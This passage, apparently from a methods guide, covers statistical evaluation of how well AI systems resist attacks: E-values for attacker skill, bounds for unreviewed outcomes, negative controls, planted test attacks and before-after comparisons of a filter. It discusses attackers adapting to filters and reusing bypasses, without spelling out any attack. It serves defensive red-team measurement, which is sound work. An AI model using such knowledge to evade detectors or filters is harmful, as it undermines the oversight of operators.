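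The rarity of extreme cases limits bias less for attacks than in medicine, because a patient with an extreme combination of traits counts once, while one exceptional attacker can send thousands of prompts. The evaluator should therefore consider what share of the *attacks* comes from such people. If one expert sends a tenth of the attacks on A and none on B, $g$ is infinite, and the limit that the E-value formula puts on the bias depends only on $h$.

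The way researchers have used E-values supports some of the criticism. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed 87 papers with 516 E-values. Sjölander and Greenland report that the median was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding unlikely to affect their results and 1.88 where they thought it likely. The researchers apparently gave the size of the E-value little weight in that judgment. Kaufman (2020) called the measure a sensitivity analysis "dumbed down to a single number".

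VanderWeele and Mathur answer that it would help if researchers named the likely hidden traits, reported the E-value for the confidence limit, and compared it with known effects. Both sides agree that an E-value is most useful when researchers are worried about one specific trait. Attackers differ in skill, pay, patience, tools and prior knowledge, so an evaluator should treat a small E-value as a warning and rely on a large one only when other evidence supports the same conclusion. VanderWeele and Ding also stress that the E-value covers only confounding. Evaluators need to account for judges' errors and missing outcomes separately.

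### Bounds for attacks whose outcome nobody checked

Suppose Systems X and Y each receive 1,000 attacks, but reviewers have checked only some of the outcomes. If we assume nothing about the rest, each system's attack success rate could lie anywhere between two limits: the rate if every unreviewed attack failed and the rate if every one succeeded. People often call these limits *Manski bounds*, after the economist Charles Manski.

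| | Reviewed | Successes found | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 300 | 30 | 30 / 1,000 = 3% | 730 / 1,000 = 73% |
| System Y | 900 | 90 | 90 / 1,000 = 9% | 190 / 1,000 = 19% |

On each system, 10% of the reviewed attacks succeeded. Without further assumptions, we can't tell which system has the lower overall success rate, because the ranges of possible rates overlap. Each range is as wide as the share of attacks that reviewers didn't check, which is 70% for X and 10% for Y. Receiving more attacks would not narrow the ranges if reviewers kept checking the same shares.

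The ranges narrow if we assume that the unreviewed attacks succeeded no more often than the reviewed ones, which may be reasonable if reviewers start with the most alarming cases. X's rate is then between 3% and 10%, and Y's is between 9% and 10%, so X's rate is at most one percentage point higher than Y's. This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption, which would be wrong if the most dangerous successes were the ones that looked harmless.

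Checking a random sample is safer. Suppose reviewers draw 200 of X's 700 unreviewed attacks at random and find that 80 succeeded. The estimate for all 700 would be about 280 successes, which puts X's overall rate at (30 + 280) / 1,000 = 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 36%. Even if all of Y's unreviewed attacks had succeeded, Y's rate would be only 19%, so X let through more. If only 20 of the 200 had succeeded, X's interval would run from about 7% to 14%, and the reviewers would also need to check Y's remaining 100 attacks.

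The sample must be random, because checking another 200 cases from the top of the reviewers' queue would shrink the range only by the share of attacks checked. The bounds also require a known number of attacks. If a detector missed some attacks, they aren't among the 1,000, and the true rate could lie outside the bounds.

Worst-case bounds can also serve as a starting point for sensitivity analysis, as in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The 8,000 skilled attacks that reached B were never tried on A, so without assumptions their success rate against A could be anything from 0% to 100%. An evaluator might assume that the skilled attacks on A were at most 1.2 times as likely to succeed against A as the skilled attacks on B would have been. A would then have let through at least 40% / 1.2 = 33% of the skilled attacks on B, still more than the 30% that succeeded on B. B's advantage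 would disappear only if this factor reached 1.33. An expert may find it easier to judge this one factor than to guess $g$ and $h$ separately.

### Attacks whose success should not depend on the system

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the evaluator knows there should be no difference. If a difference appears anyway, something other than the systems' robustness must be causing it. Suppose A and B scan uploaded files with the same outside service, using the same version and settings. Attacks on the scanner should succeed equally often on both systems if their attackers are equally good.

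Now suppose that the skilled attackers make 1,000 attempts on A's scanner and 8,000 on B's, and that they succeed in 12% of the attempts on A's and 9% of those on B's. The gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 5. The two scanners are identical, so A's attackers were probably better. The risk ratio is 1.33, the same as for the main attacks, so the difference in skill could account for B's whole lead in the main attacks.

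Dividing the main ratio by the control ratio would remove this difference only if skill helped equally against the scanner and the model. That is a strong assumption, since someone good at defeating file scanners may be poor at persuading a language model. Equal rates on the scanner would be only partly reassuring, because the attackers could still differ in a skill that matters only against models. The evaluator must also confirm that the scanner is the same, since a different upload limit alone could produce a gap.

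### Planted attacks of known difficulty

An evaluator can also plant test attacks in live traffic, using accounts that hold nothing of value. These attacks pass through the same filters, account limits and detectors as real ones, and the evaluator knows their difficulty from earlier tests on a third system. Unlike real attackers, the evaluator sends the same attacks to both systems.

Suppose that 35% of 1,000 planted attacks succeed on A and 35% on B, while real skilled attacks succeed 40% of the time on A and 30% on B. The systems are about equally robust to the planted attacks, within a margin of error of about 4 points or less, so the ten-point gap is most likely due to a difference between the real attackers. If the planted attacks had also succeeded 40% of the time on A and 30% on B, that explanation would be much weaker.

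Operators can also use planted attacks to correct the records of Systems T and U, which included only the successful attacks that the detectors caught, 30 for T and 54 for U. If each operator plants 100 successful attacks, and T's detector catches 30 while U's catches 90, dividing the recorded numbers by these catch rates gives estimates of 100 successful attacks for T and 60 for U. Because the catch rates are subject to chance, T's true number could be anywhere from about 75 to 141 and U's from about 57 to 66, so T still has more successful attacks.

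All of this assumes that real attacks resemble the planted ones. A detector that has learned to recognise the planted attacks will also catch a larger share of them than of real attacks. The evaluator therefore has to write new planted attacks regularly and keep them secret from the people who tune the detectors. The evaluator also has to exclude planted attacks from the count of real ones.

### Comparing one system before and after a change

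When an operator changes a system on a known date, the evaluator can compare its attack success rate just before and just after the change. If the same people keep attacking it, their hidden traits cancel out. The change in WildChat conversations in June 2023, described earlier, is an example from real use. If an operator replaces System A with System B, the evaluator can use the same method to compare the two systems directly.

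The weakness is that attackers may change at the same time, as they did when System V got its filter. Comparing skilled attacks separately helps, but their success rate could still have changed for other reasons.

A second system that did not change can show what would have happened without the filter. Skilled attacks on V succeeded 40% of the time before the filter and 35% after. Suppose that on an unchanged System N, the rate fell from 42% to 39% over the same months. If V would have followed the same trend, the filter caused only 2 points of its 5-point drop. With 1,000 skilled attacks on each system in each period, the margin of error on that 2-point estimate is about 6 points, so the filter may have had no effect on skilled attacks.

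This method, called *difference-in-differences*, fails if the change to V also affects the comparison system. System W would be a poor choice because it received the crude attackers who left V. The evaluator can check the assumption of a common trend by seeing whether the two rates moved together in earlier months.

Comparing short periods before and after the change leaves less time for the attackers to be replaced, but also less time for them to adapt. A filter that stops half of all attacks in its first week may stop few two months later. If it is safe, the operator can switch the filter on and off in randomly chosen weeks. If attacks succeed less often in most of the weeks with the filter on, a coincidental change in the attackers is unlikely to be the explanation. However, anyone who finds a way past the filter in one week can use it again in later weeks.
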